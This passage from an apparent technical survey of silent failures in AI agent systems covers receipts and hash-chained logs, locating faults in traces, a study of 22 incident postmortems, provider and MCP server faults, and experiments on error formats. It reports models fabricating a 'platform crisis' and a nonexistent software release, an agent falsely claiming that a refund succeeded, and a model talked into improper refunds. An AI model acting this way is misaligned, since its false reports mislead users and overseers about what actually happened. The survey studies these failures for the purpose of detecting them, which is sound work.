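Neither of the last two rows of the table replaces the other, because the receiver's state shows how things are now, while a signed receipt records what the receiver stated at one moment. If the refund fails after ten days, the shop can hold a valid receipt for a refund that the ledger lists as failed.

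### Signed receipts and hash-chained logs

A signed receipt relies on a pair of keys. The receiver keeps the private key secret and publishes the other one. For a refund, the procedure would be:

1. The shop sends its request, with an idempotency key.
2. The receiver processes it and writes a short statement: the refund's ID, the payment, the amount, the status, the time and the idempotency key of the request.
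3. It hashes the statement, so that changing a single character would change the hash, and signs the hash with its private key.
4. The shop, or anyone else, checks the signature with the public key. If somebody has altered the statement, the check fails.
5. A checker compares the fields of the statement with the shop's order record.

Most of the value for the shop is in the last step, and the signature doesn't help with it. The signature establishes that the receiver made the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the refund was correct or still stands. A receipt for a forty-cent refund is valid even if the refund should have been forty dollars. If the statement leaves out the idempotency key or the payment, an agent can present a real receipt from another customer's refund, by mistake or deliberately. If the receiver signs when a request enters its queue, before processing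 it, the receipt proves only that the request arrived. A missing receipt doesn't show whether the refund went through, because the receipt may have been lost in transit.

An ordinary reply over an encrypted connection is weaker evidence. The shop's software can tell that the reply came from Stripe, but nobody else can verify this from a saved copy. Stripe signs its event notifications, such as refund.failed, with a secret it shares with the shop, so the shop can reject forgeries. The signature wouldn't prove to an outsider that Stripe sent the notification, because anyone with the shop's copy of the secret could produce the same signature, including an agent that can read the shop's configuration files.

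Hash chains protect a whole log, not one statement. Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on be the entries in order. The log stores with each entry a hash of that entry joined to the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the shop's log has four entries: the customer's message, the refund request, Stripe's rejection and the agent's reply. If someone deletes the rejection, the hash stored with the reply no longer matches the entries before it, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice.

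The person who deleted the entry could also recompute the later hashes, and the new chain would be consistent. So the shop has to regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as an auditor, who doesn't need to see the entries. If the recomputed chain doesn't reproduce a hash that the auditor holds, something before that point has changed. Entries added since the last hash was sent can still be edited, or removed from the end of the chain, without detection.

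A hash chain also preserves whatever went into it. In the green trace above, the tool discarded Stripe's rejection before any log could record it, so the chain would have three entries, pass every check and contain no sign of the failure. If the agent's false claim is an entry, the chain proves only that the agent made it. Chains and signatures are useful against tampering and in disputes over who said what. Querying Stripe's ledger is more useful to the shop for the more common problem of a tool reporting the wrong thing.

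### Locating the fault in a trace

Once the shop knows a refund is missing, someone has to find out why, usually by reading the trace or asking a model to read it. Reading logs can also reveal faults in the tests used to evaluate agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had LLM judges assess whether the grading was correct, and then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had an answer marked correct that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors.

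Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 (the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%. However, the search began with tasks that agents nearly always failed, and the two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the tasks removed. Removing the half of a test that agents almost always fail will roughly double the score whether or not those tasks are faulty. The finding therefore depends on the manual check of each task, not on the size of the increase.

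The same logs showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into improper refunds, credits or upgrades about four times as often. Kirgis and colleagues say such an analysis requires the grader's input and decision, as well as the full instructions the agent received, which may be spread over the benchmark, the runtime and the provider. They also call for validating a judge model's labels on runs that weren't used to write its instructions. They argue that using a judge does more than move the problem to another unreliable model, because looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps.

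Finding the step where a run went wrong is difficult, even with logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, built from failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

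Later results on the same data are better but still low. *DAAF* (2026) reports that its method found the exact step in 48.02% of logs from agent teams assembled by an algorithm and 25.86% of logs from teams designed by people. AgentDebugX reached 42.06% and 18.97% in the same comparison. A newer model doesn't reliably help. With GPT-5.1, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) got 25.40% on the algorithm-assembled set, no better than a simple baseline that reads the log one step at a time. Near misses might be good enough for an engineer who reads the neighbouring steps anyway. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that most guesses on the algorithm-assembled set were within five steps of the correct one, but many on the human-designed set were more than 30 steps away.

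The reference labels for where a run failed may be part of the problem. *Diagnosing with Insights* found runs with more than one plausible failure point, and many of the wrong GPT-5.1 answers it reviewed named a later step in the same chain of events. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, avoids this ambiguity by planting errors at known locations, though these may differ from the errors agents make on their own.

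Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced the answer key with an experiment. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent on tasks that it sometimes solved, restored the exact state after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates

V(hₜ) = the probability of success, given everything up to step t

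and the loss at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). Over a failed run the losses add up to the agent's initial chance of success, so each step gets its share of the blame. The decisive step is the one with the largest loss. This took 15,576 continuations, about 331 for each failed run.

Four OpenAI models then read the transcripts and marked the first mistake they found. Of their 188 answers, 26 were "no mistake" and only seven named the decisive step. At 107 of the 162 marked steps, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. Some of those 107 were also among the 43 marks that came after the run was almost certainly lost. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A software engineer who read 30 of the failed runs did only slightly better, placing two of 23 marks on the decisive step. The engineer flagged only one of the ten successful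 runs, however.

The readers may still have been right about the mistakes, despite these numbers. V measures a step against what this agent usually does. If the agent misreads the same file in nearly every attempt, its chance of success is already low before it opens the file, so V hardly moves when it does, though an engineer would still want to fix the misreading. The decisive step is also uncertain in many runs, because Shen and colleagues had the larger sample of continuations on both sides of it in only 13 of the 47. The experiment does directly test whether the marks are useful for recovery. Restarting the agent where the measurements indicated raised its expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a judge's mark lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

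Even knowing which step failed may not be enough. *BenchTrace* (2026) asked agents to reflect on a failed run, then tested whether they avoided the same failure. Agents that detected the failure, located it and diagnosed its cause correctly did significantly better. Locating the failure correctly was, on its own, associated with worse avoidance, perhaps because an agent that knows where it failed but is wrong about why will change the wrong thing. In the lamp example, a trace might lead an engineer to the create_refund span within minutes, but it would not include the reason for Stripe's rejection, because the tool discarded the error before it could be recorded.

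## Incident studies of systems in production

When a trace doesn't show why a refund failed, an engineer may still recognise the fault from written accounts of earlier failures. Wu has published a postmortem, a written reconstruction of what went wrong and why, for each of 22 silent failures in a single personal-assistant runtime. Other researchers have studied the services that run models and the MCP servers that host tools, which agent runtimes depend on. Each of those studies covers hundreds of cases, but in much less detail.

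### One assistant, 22 incidents

Wu's assistant runs on one Mac and reaches its owner through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect articles and notes, use a model from one of eight providers to analyse them, and send the owner the results. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests, which run small pieces of code on made-up inputs, and a daily audit of 827 checks on the code, the configuration and the running system.

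The study includes every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached production, involved a period when the system was failing but all automated indicators stayed green, and ended in a full postmortem. This excludes failures that a test or alarm caught in time and failures that nobody has noticed yet.

Wu designed, owns and operates the system. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped to build it, co-wrote the postmortems and drafted the paper, which is still a preprint. Wu and Claude also classified the incidents without independent annotators, so there is no measure of whether other readers would classify them the same way. Wu accepts that reasonable observers might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents were silent. The postmortems are public, so outsiders can check the reasoning in each case. The study is therefore good evidence that silent failures can happen, but it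 doesn't show reliably how often they happen in other systems.

### Five ways for an error to go unnoticed

Wu first sorted the incidents by the job or file that failed, then dropped that scheme because the same fault kept appearing in unrelated jobs. The final scheme has five classes, based on how the error escaped notice.

In the first class, the code is correct but the machine it runs on behaves unexpectedly. The assistant's watchdog script, which monitored other parts of the system, worked on the Linux machine used for development. On the Mac, a text-processing tool aborted whenever it encountered an invalid character, which crashed the script. Nothing monitored the watchdog, so it stayed down for seven days.

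Four incidents came from wrong assumptions about the production system. In one, a function searched for a registry file in three locations, none of which contained it. The function then ran in a fallback mode for five days and recorded this in a log line that nobody read. Its unit tests passed because the test files were based on the same wrong assumption about the registry's location.

In five more, a program discarded an error or left out its cause, as in an alert that read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The audit had a similar fault. Its summary counted the checks that returned "fail" but not those that crashed and returned "error", so it reported that every rule held when some checks had stopped working.

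The largest class, with eight incidents, covers steps that nobody carried out and diagnostic tools that gave misleading results. In one case, a new daily job was finished, tested and registered, but nobody ran the command to schedule it. According to a blog post by Wu (2026), the job missed two evening runs before the owner noticed, 48 hours later. A job that never starts writes no log, and bugs in two scheduling tools also hid the omission.

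The runtime now compares what its configuration files declare with what is running. Sample output in the blog post shows that all 36 declared jobs were on the schedule, but only two of the seven declared providers were available as fallbacks because the other five had no access keys. A team that counts the fallback providers in its configuration file could also overestimate how many it has.

### From a malformed character to an invented crisis

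The last class, fabrication, has four incidents. In these, the user receives a false account that looks like ordinary output. Wu's main example began in a nightly job that looked for common themes in about 290 notes. The job used one set of model calls to extract findings from the notes and another to combine them.

1. Some text from the web contained a surrogate, which is half of a two-part code for a single character and isn't valid alone.
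2. The job was writing a request to the model when it reached the surrogate and raised an error, which left the request incomplete.
3. The adapter, the part of the runtime that forwards requests to providers, rejected the incomplete request with status code 400 and the message "Bad JSON".
4. The job's logging function printed this message to standard output, the stream that programs use for their results. The calling script was collecting everything on that stream as findings, so it saved the error messages in its cache.
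5. The second set of model calls received the error messages in place of findings. The model produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a website that hosts AI models.
6. The runtime sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

Wu suggests that a story about platform trouble was the most probable continuation of text full of error codes. That is a reasonable guess, but no experiment tested it. The most important repair, only a few characters long, kept the log out of the cache by sending it to standard error, a second output stream that programs use for diagnostic messages.

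Wu also added instructions against fabrication to the prompts of every job that calls a model. In the affected job, the targeted patterns, such as long causal chains and conclusions introduced by "therefore", became 53% to 92% less frequent. These percentages measure only changes in wording, and a model can still invent a crisis without using the targeted patterns.

The paper's data don't support its claim that fabrication is the dominant kind of failure in agent systems. Fabrication accounts for four of the 22 incidents, half as many as the omission class. In one of the four, a model call failed, and an ordinary script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had produced it. In another, the model announced a software release that had never happened, after the runtime gave it accurate but unlabelled background material. In the third, an old system alert remained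 in the chat history, and the model answered an unrelated question with instructions to change a privacy setting on the Mac. The fourth, the platform crisis, is the only case in which a model turned raw error messages into a story.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu's postmortems divide the cause of an incident into three parts. The trigger is the event that starts it, the amplifier is the design flaw that lets it spread, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it. In the platform crisis, the surrogate was the trigger, and the script that treated log messages as findings was the amplifier.

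Several problems hid a nine-hour outage of the assistant's gateway. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A program that checked whether the gateway was running logged a warning but sent no alert. The restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway had come back, a false completion claim from a program with no language model.

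In the lamp refund, the trigger is Stripe's rejection, the amplifier is the tool that catches the exception and returns empty text as a success, and the concealer is a dashboard that counts finished runs. The shop could remove the trigger by correcting the request, but the next rejection, for a different reason, would go unnoticed in the same way.

Wu argues that fixing only the trigger is cosmetic, because the possible triggers are endless, while a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers. One bug in the study came from a missing import, a line that loads a code library. The operators fixed it in one script, but two days later an automated editing tool introduced the same bug into eight others. A guard that kept jobs running after errors then skipped the new validation code in all eight, and every test passed.

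After such cases, the operators began turning lessons into scanners, programs that search the whole code base for a known mistake. Wu reports that no mistake covered by a scanner has returned. The study lasted only eight weeks, however, so some mistakes had little time to return after their scanners were added.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

A person found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing that something was wrong or missing. For example, the owner noticed that a digest seemed shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. The 70% is an estimate, as Wu describes the shares as qualitative and lists the other sources of discovery as "high", "rising" and "approximately zero" instead of giving counts. The share for unit tests is near zero because the study could not include failures that the tests caught.

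The owner now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, with no programming allowed. A model also reviews the previous day's output and has found real problems, including a fabrication. But the model reviewer had two bugs, one of which made it falsely report that a text was cut off.

The 70% may not carry over to a refund desk. The assistant's owner built the system, reads its output every day and knows what a normal digest looks like. A shop's customer sees one message, and it looks the same whether or not the refund exists. Human readers working for the shop would have to compare a sample of conversations with Stripe's ledger, because they could learn very little from the messages alone.

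Wu reports that the silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour case began when the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, a file reserved for the runtime. Any text in that file switched on a mode in which the model sent a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention, and the gateway deleted that acknowledgement before delivery. The owner therefore saw no reply to their messages for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed. The runtime now blocks the model from writing to reserved files.

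In the 60-day case, a backup to an external disk kept failing with a permission error. Over several weeks the operators tested and rejected six explanations. The cause was a macOS default that denies scheduled jobs full access to the disk. The same restriction had made the operators' diagnostic tools return nothing, which the operators recorded as a normal result. The tools now record a refusal separately from an empty result. A refund checker needs the same distinction, because it can receive an empty list either when no refunds have failed or when its account isn't allowed to list refunds.

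Wu proposes that operators report percentiles of silence duration, the time a failure goes unnoticed, alongside repair time. In this study, finding a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as fixing it. The measure is useful because a count of missing refunds does not show whether a shop learned of them within an hour or after a month.

The backup case, however, shows that silence is hard to define. Wu calls the same 60 days both a silence and an investigation, and the operators were working on the problem for weeks of it. The case may still fit Wu's definition of silent, which requires that no usable signal reaches a person, but the 60 days then include time spent on diagnosis. A shop could avoid this confusion by measuring from when a refund fails to when a person learns that the money is missing, whether or not they know why.

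The percentiles would also be too low. A failure that began two weeks before the study ended could be included only if somebody noticed it within those two weeks. Failures that went unnoticed for a long time are therefore under-represented, and the number missing is unknown. The 60-day case is in the data only because it began before the study's 54-day window opened.

According to Wu, how long a fault went unnoticed depended on where it was, not on how complex the code was. Faults in ordinary code tended to surface at the next test or run. Those that went unnoticed for weeks were in deployment, operating-system permissions and the monitoring itself, where no tests were running. This explanation fits the cases described, but Wu's evidence for it is a grouping of 22 incidents, which is too few to separate the effect of location from other causes.

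### What the audit prevented

Partway through the study, Wu and Claude reviewed the first 15 incidents. They found that the audit, as it stood before each incident, could not have prevented any of them, though there was a partial early warning in two cases. The checks they added afterwards would block a repeat of 13. In 12 of the 15, the audit had missed the problem because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. Wu concludes that an audit prevents old failures from returning but doesn't predict new ones.

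The audit's score of 0 of 15 doesn't measure how well it prevents failures, because the study includes only incidents in which all automated indicators, including the audit, stayed green. If the audit had stopped a hundred other problems before they reached production, its score would have been the same. Wu acknowledges this kind of selection for the unit tests but not for the audit. To estimate a prevention rate, the operators would also have needed to count the problems the audit caught.

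The figure of 13 out of 15 is a prediction, not a count of repeats that the checks blocked. It counts any incident for which the operators rated the new protection as at least "half" effective. A separate exercise gives the figure some support. The operators recreated ten known incidents and added six faults where they suspected the audit was weak. The audit detected all 16, but only after the operators had added more checks in response to an earlier attempt.

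Most of the missed problems belonged to categories with no checks. For example, if a shop's audit covers only failed and duplicate refunds, adding more checks of the same kind won't reveal that the agent is refunding the wrong orders.

### Breaking a system to test its checks

When a check never reports a problem, the system may be healthy or the check may be doing nothing. In Wu's audit, the program that ran the checks looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but the operators had put the code for 67 checks in a field with a different name. For months, the program found an empty string for each of those checks, ran it without error and recorded a pass. The 67 checks were about 8% of the final total of 827.

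The operators found the fault through what Wu calls sabotage validation. Whenever they add a check, they create the problem it should detect, confirm that the check fails, and then undo the damage. One new check passed with the problem in place, and while looking for the reason, they found the other 67. The practice also exposed checks that could never fail because they searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own source.

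A shop could test its alert for refunds without a refund ID in the same way. In a test copy of the system, an engineer would make the refund tool return an empty result marked as successful. If no alert arrives, the shop has found the fault without losing money. The engineer should check that the alert reaches the person who is supposed to read it, because in Wu's gateway outage a warning reached only a log.

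Programmers have long tested their tests in a similar way, by planting small faults in their code. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that test suites which catch more planted faults also tend to catch more real ones under controlled conditions. But sabotage shows only that a check detected one version of a problem on one day, and a later configuration change can disable the check again. It also can't help with problems that nobody has thought to plant.

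### Incidents at a model provider

One step further from the user, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents at a Microsoft service that runs language models. (Their co-author is Kai Wu, not the Wei Wu who runs the personal assistant.) They covered every incident from April to June 2025 with a severity of 2 or 2.5, on a scale from 0 (most critical) to 4 (least critical). Five engineers assigned each incident to one of four categories:

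| Category | Incidents | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 (60%) | Timeouts, exhausted memory or processors, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Faulty machines, wrong deployment settings |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Missing or wrong request headers |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Software rollouts, misconfigured alerts, altered error codes |

The classification is more reliable than Wu's. The engineers relabelled a sample of 31 incidents and agreed with the original labels about 90% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89.

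In the study by Ranganathan and colleagues, automated monitoring detected 115 of the 156 incidents (74%) before a customer reported them. In Wu's study, a person found roughly the same share. The results are compatible because the studies selected opposite kinds of failure. Ranganathan and colleagues chose incidents severe enough to affect customers, which usually produce a burst of errors, while Wu chose incidents that produced no alarm. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) also selected part of its data for high severity. None of these studies can show what fraction of all failures are silent.

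The small share of incidents categorized as operations probably understates monitoring's role. Each incident has only one category, and when several causes contributed, the engineers chose the one that came first in the incident summary. A timeout that the alarms missed would therefore usually count as an engine failure. At least 41 incidents were not detected automatically, but only six are in the operations category.

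Most of the incidents (96%) affected a single endpoint, meaning one of the addresses at which the service offers a model. This may be the most useful finding for people who run agents, because a gateway that can switch to another endpoint should keep working during most such incidents.

Ranganathan and colleagues also describe long requests for which the provider's front end returned a timeout (code 408) while the machines behind it went on to finish the work and report success. For a model call, this wastes a response and leads to a retry. If a refund tool behaved this way, the refund would go through but the agent would treat it as failed.

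The engineers responded by sending output in pieces as the model produced it, which keeps the connection active. For one customer, the share of requests ending in a 408 error fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. The paper reports similar improvements for other customers, but there was no comparison group, and the paper presents the figure only as a sign of the direction of change.

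### Faults in MCP servers

Two research teams collected bug reports from public Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers on GitHub. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, started from 3,282 bug reports and assigned 419 labels to the 407 that concerned MCP. Owotogbe and colleagues classified 833 discussions of faults that occurred while a server was running. The two collections probably share some servers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

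Owotogbe and colleagues and Taraghi and colleagues both found servers that reported success when the action had failed. Owotogbe and colleagues include this among faults in returning a tool's result, and compare it with gray failure. Taraghi and colleagues found five cases in which the server's log recorded a successful operation that hadn't had its intended effect. These five make up about 1% of the 419 labels, but that isn't the rate at which such failures occur, because bugs are reported only when someone notices them and this kind is easy to miss.

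Surveys of developers gave much higher numbers, but for broader categories that include oversized and badly formatted responses as well as false successes. Of the 55 respondents to the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, 67% had encountered faults in returning tool results. Among the 41 respondents to the survey by Taraghi and colleagues, the most common fault was in handling tool responses, also at 67%. Only about 4.6% of the developers that Owotogbe and colleagues invited completed the survey, and people who had struggled with such faults may have been more willing to answer.

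Owotogbe and colleagues report that developers had experienced 20 of the 27 types of fault on average, but this headline figure is also doubtful. The average in their detailed results is 44%, or about 12 of 27. The survey covered an earlier list of 45 faults, and 44% of 45 is about 20, so the 20 may have come from that list.

The fault behind the platform crisis, printing log lines to standard output, appears in both collections. Many MCP servers use standard output to exchange messages with the runtime, and the protocol allows only valid messages there. When a server prints a log line, the runtime can't parse it and the connection may fail, which somebody notices. Wu's script accepted any text as a finding, so the same mistake went unnoticed until an article had been based on it. A strict format between two components can make this kind of failure visible, but it doesn't catch wrong content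 that fits the format, such as an empty result marked as a success.

Wu concludes, as do Taraghi and colleagues, that faults gather at the boundaries between components. Wu's example is a set of simple, correct parts that fail in a combination nobody tested. Taraghi and colleagues found that 88% of their labels fall into three categories: the server's own setup, its connection to tools and its connection to the runtime. But they defined their categories by location, and the setup category contains many ordinary problems, such as missing software packages. The Microsoft study found a different pattern, with most incidents coming from engines that were slow, overloaded or crashing. The main problem may be boundaries for people who assemble agents from parts, and capacity for those who run the models.

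In three of the studies, errors changed or lost their meaning as they passed between components. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute one incident mainly to the translation of error codes, and the cause of Wu's 502 alert was lost over three hops. In a bug report examined by Owotogbe and colleagues, a client asked a server for a prompt template that didn't exist. The server raised a "not found" error, but an intermediate layer replaced it with "internal error". The replacement suggests that the server is broken and that the same request might work later, whereas the original error would have shown a model that it needed to try another name.

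## Experiments on how errors are reported to the model

The "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" alert in Wu's postmortems started out as an error with a clear cause. An evening digest failed on two consecutive days. The runtime's circuit breaker, a switch that stops requests to a failing service, had cut off the first-choice provider, so the digest's request went to a fallback. Daytime jobs had already used up the fallback's free quota, and its response contained this explanation. The explanation then disappeared over three hops:

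1. The adapter, which forwards requests to providers, wrapped the response in a new error with status code 502. That code means only that a server further along gave a bad answer.
2. The proxy, the next program on the way back, read the new error's short description but not its body, where the explanation was.
3. The client that had made the request kept the code and its standard name, and discarded the rest.

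Wu considers each of these steps reasonable on its own. The owner could have solved the problem by moving some daytime jobs or buying more quota, but "Bad Gateway" suggests a broken server, and the usual response to that is to wait and try again. The operators later adopted a rule that every layer must pass on the original cause.

### The 502 as a structured error

A structured error puts its information in named fields that a program can read, instead of leaving everything in a sentence. For the failed digest, it could look like this:

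| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Quota exhausted | A program can choose a response without interpreting prose |
| Original cause | The provider's own code and message, unedited | A person or model can check whether the category is right |
| Layer | Fallback provider, used because the first choice was cut off | An engineer knows where to look |
| Retry safety | Harmless to repeat, but no use until the quota resets | The runtime knows whether and when to try again |
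| Partial output | None | The next step knows what it can still use |

The retry field has to show both whether repeating a request could do damage and whether it could work, which a single true-or-false field called "retryable" can't do. Repeating the digest request is harmless but pointless until the quota resets. Repeating a refund request that timed out may well succeed and pay the customer twice.

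Only the adapter receives the provider's response, so it must fill in the cause and the layer, including the reason the first-choice provider was unavailable. The proxy may add a line about its own part, but it must forward the cause and any unrecognised fields unchanged. The client must include the cause in the alert. If a component can't identify the cause, it should enter "unknown" rather than a guess, because the next component may act on the guess. Wu adds that errors often go into another model's prompt, where an error that has lost detail can lead directly to a fabrication like the invented platform crisis.

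### Failure formats in LDP and MCP

The LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), which lets one agent hand work to another, has an error format much like this one. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, replaced the protocol's free-text errors with a record that contains a category, a severity, a retry flag and any partial output. There are seven categories:

| Category | Retry? | Typical response |
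|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Yes | Try again or use another agent |
| Transport | Yes | Try again, waiting longer each time |
| Session | Yes | Set up the session again |
| Policy | No | Escalate |
| Capability | No | Choose another agent |
| Quality | No | Accept the output with a warning |
| Identity | No | Treat as an authentication failure |

Including partial output in an error report helps when the work broke a rule but may still be useful. In Prakash's example, an agent with a 6,000-token budget for a summary uses 8,200. The client reports a policy failure but attaches the summary, so the agent that requested it can decide whether to use it.

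The exhausted quota doesn't clearly fit any of the seven categories. A program that filed it under "transport" would keep retrying without success, while one that filed it under "capability" would switch to another agent, which might work. Prakash describes no field for the original cause, so the recipient couldn't correct a wrong choice. A refund request that timed out would probably fall under "runtime" or "transport", and the table recommends a retry for both. Prakash's experiments measure how well the protocol selects agents and how much processing it adds, but not whether typed failures help with recovery.

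*Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) explains that under MCP's 28 July 2026 revision, a protocol error has a numeric code, a message and optional data, while a tool execution error, marked `isError`, has a text explanation and sometimes structured content. The revision has a separate result type for requesting missing input, but for ordinary execution errors it defines no standard field for the cause, what to fix, how long to wait or whether a retry is safe.

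Older protocols keep instructions for software apart from explanations for people. HTTP puts retry delays in a Retry-After header, and under its Problem Details format, clients should not base automatic decisions on the explanatory text. By contrast, the official guidance for one widely used MCP library is that server authors should put recovery hints in the text.

To test this in practice, Mehan drew 54 repositories from the public registry of MCP servers. Of these, 15 advertised a remote address and ten accepted a connection. Mehan sent faulty requests, such as calls to nonexistent tools and calls with the wrong argument types, which produced 21 failures. For each failure, Mehan recorded what a program could learn from the typed fields alone and what a reader could learn from the fields and the text together.

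| What the recipient can determine | From typed fields | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 of 21 | 21 |
| A broad response, such as correcting the request | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| Which tool, argument or credential to fix | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when a repeat is safe | 0 | 0 |

In the three failures that the typed fields missed, the server described an error in the text but did not mark the result as an error, so a dashboard that counts isError flags would record all three as successes. The eight cases that allowed a broad response all had code −32602, which covered five unknown tools and three invalid arguments. A program could tell from this code that the request needed correcting, but not whether to change the tool's name or an argument.

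The sample is small, Mehan coded it alone, and all ten connections used protocol versions from 2025. The zeros for typed fields are mostly due to the protocol, which doesn't define those fields. The zeros in the last row's text column are also weak evidence, because Mehan did not provoke timeouts, rate limits or half-finished writes, to avoid harming live services. Those are the failures where it matters most whether a repeat is safe.

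### What information helps the model

Extra fields in an error message help a program that branches on them, but a language model may not use them. Mehan gave two small models, Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion), the same 21 failures five times each and asked them to choose a recovery policy. Llama picked the preferred policy in 42 of 105 decisions and Qwen in 6. Adding a code for the cause lowered these counts to 39 and 5. When the message also named the right policy, Llama scored 95 with JSON (a text format with named fields) and 105 with a sentence, and Qwen scored 39 and 30. The scores with the policy named measure only whether a model follows an instruction, but the results for the cause code suggest that a label such as "quota exhausted" does little to help a very small model unless it comes with a next step.

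Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, separated the parts of an error message more carefully. Their models played 50 text-adventure games, each winnable in two steps. A model submitted a plan of up to four commands, and a separate program ran the plan and reported any invalid command. The model had four calls to produce a winning plan. In one game, a model tried to open a chest that was already open. In the raw version of the error, the program reported only that command 1 was not admissible. Other versions added the location of the mistake and the rejected command, and two also listed up to 12 commands that would have been valid at that point.

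| Feedback after a failure | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command, as JSON fields | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same three items, as JSON fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of alternatives. The JSON version won about as many games as the prose version and used somewhat fewer calls. Extra attempts did not make up for the information missing from raw errors. When Ray and Goyal raised the limit from four calls to eight on a subset of 15 games, the number of wins did not change.

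The size of the effect depends on how much of the answer a list reveals. In a game with three rooms and a two-step solution, a list of a dozen valid commands contains much of the answer. A refund tool could list the payments that are still refundable, or explain that amounts are in cents, but it couldn't list the amount this customer is owed. A tool also has to detect a failure before it can describe one. In a small programming test, Ray and Goyal ran one visible check on each of Qwen's 15 answers and kept the full test suite hidden. All 15 passed the visible check, so the model received no feedback, even though one answer was wrong.

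A study of database queries seems to contradict the idea that better feedback helps. Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, had six models translate questions into Cypher, a query language for graph databases, and ran 2,471 queries on live databases. In their standard system, a model turned each database error into advice based on the database's structure. Replacing this advice with the raw error text lowered quality by almost nothing. Removing correction altogether lowered quality by 3.1% to 12.3%, depending on the comparison, and by up to 80.7% for the weakest model. Using the same number of model calls for parallel attempts instead of corrections lowered quality by 10% to 11%.

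The results of Prokopiou and colleagues and of Ray and Goyal are compatible if an error's usefulness depends on the information it contains rather than how polished it is. A database usually reports which part of a query it couldn't process, so its raw error may already contain most of what the advice would add. The raw error in the text adventures left out the valid commands, and the 502 contained no useful detail. Before building an elaborate error format, a team should therefore check whether its tools already return useful messages that some layer discards.

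A strict format may also change which mistakes a model makes without reducing their number. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested a very small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on eight software-diagnosis tasks. The model received the rules for each tool as prose, as a schema (a formal description of the allowed arguments), or as a schema with detailed error reports for each field.

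| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls in an invalid format | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when executed | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows add up to 6.86 bad calls with prose and 6.75 with either kind of schema. A call in an invalid format can't be counted as unhelpful, so part of the rise in unhelpful calls probably comes from the same weak decisions being made in a valid format. The detailed errors made no difference to any of these averages, but the model completed no tasks under any condition, so this result doesn't show whether better errors would help a capable model. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) later introduced a benchmark of 6,800 tasks, on which methods that used schemas recovered better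 from particular faults but overall success remained limited.

### How a record of failure can encourage a repeat

Most runtimes add a failed call and its error message to the conversation and expect the model to avoid the same mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this expectation on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Let C be the context before the attempt, a the failed call and o the error message. The corrective gain is

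G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o)

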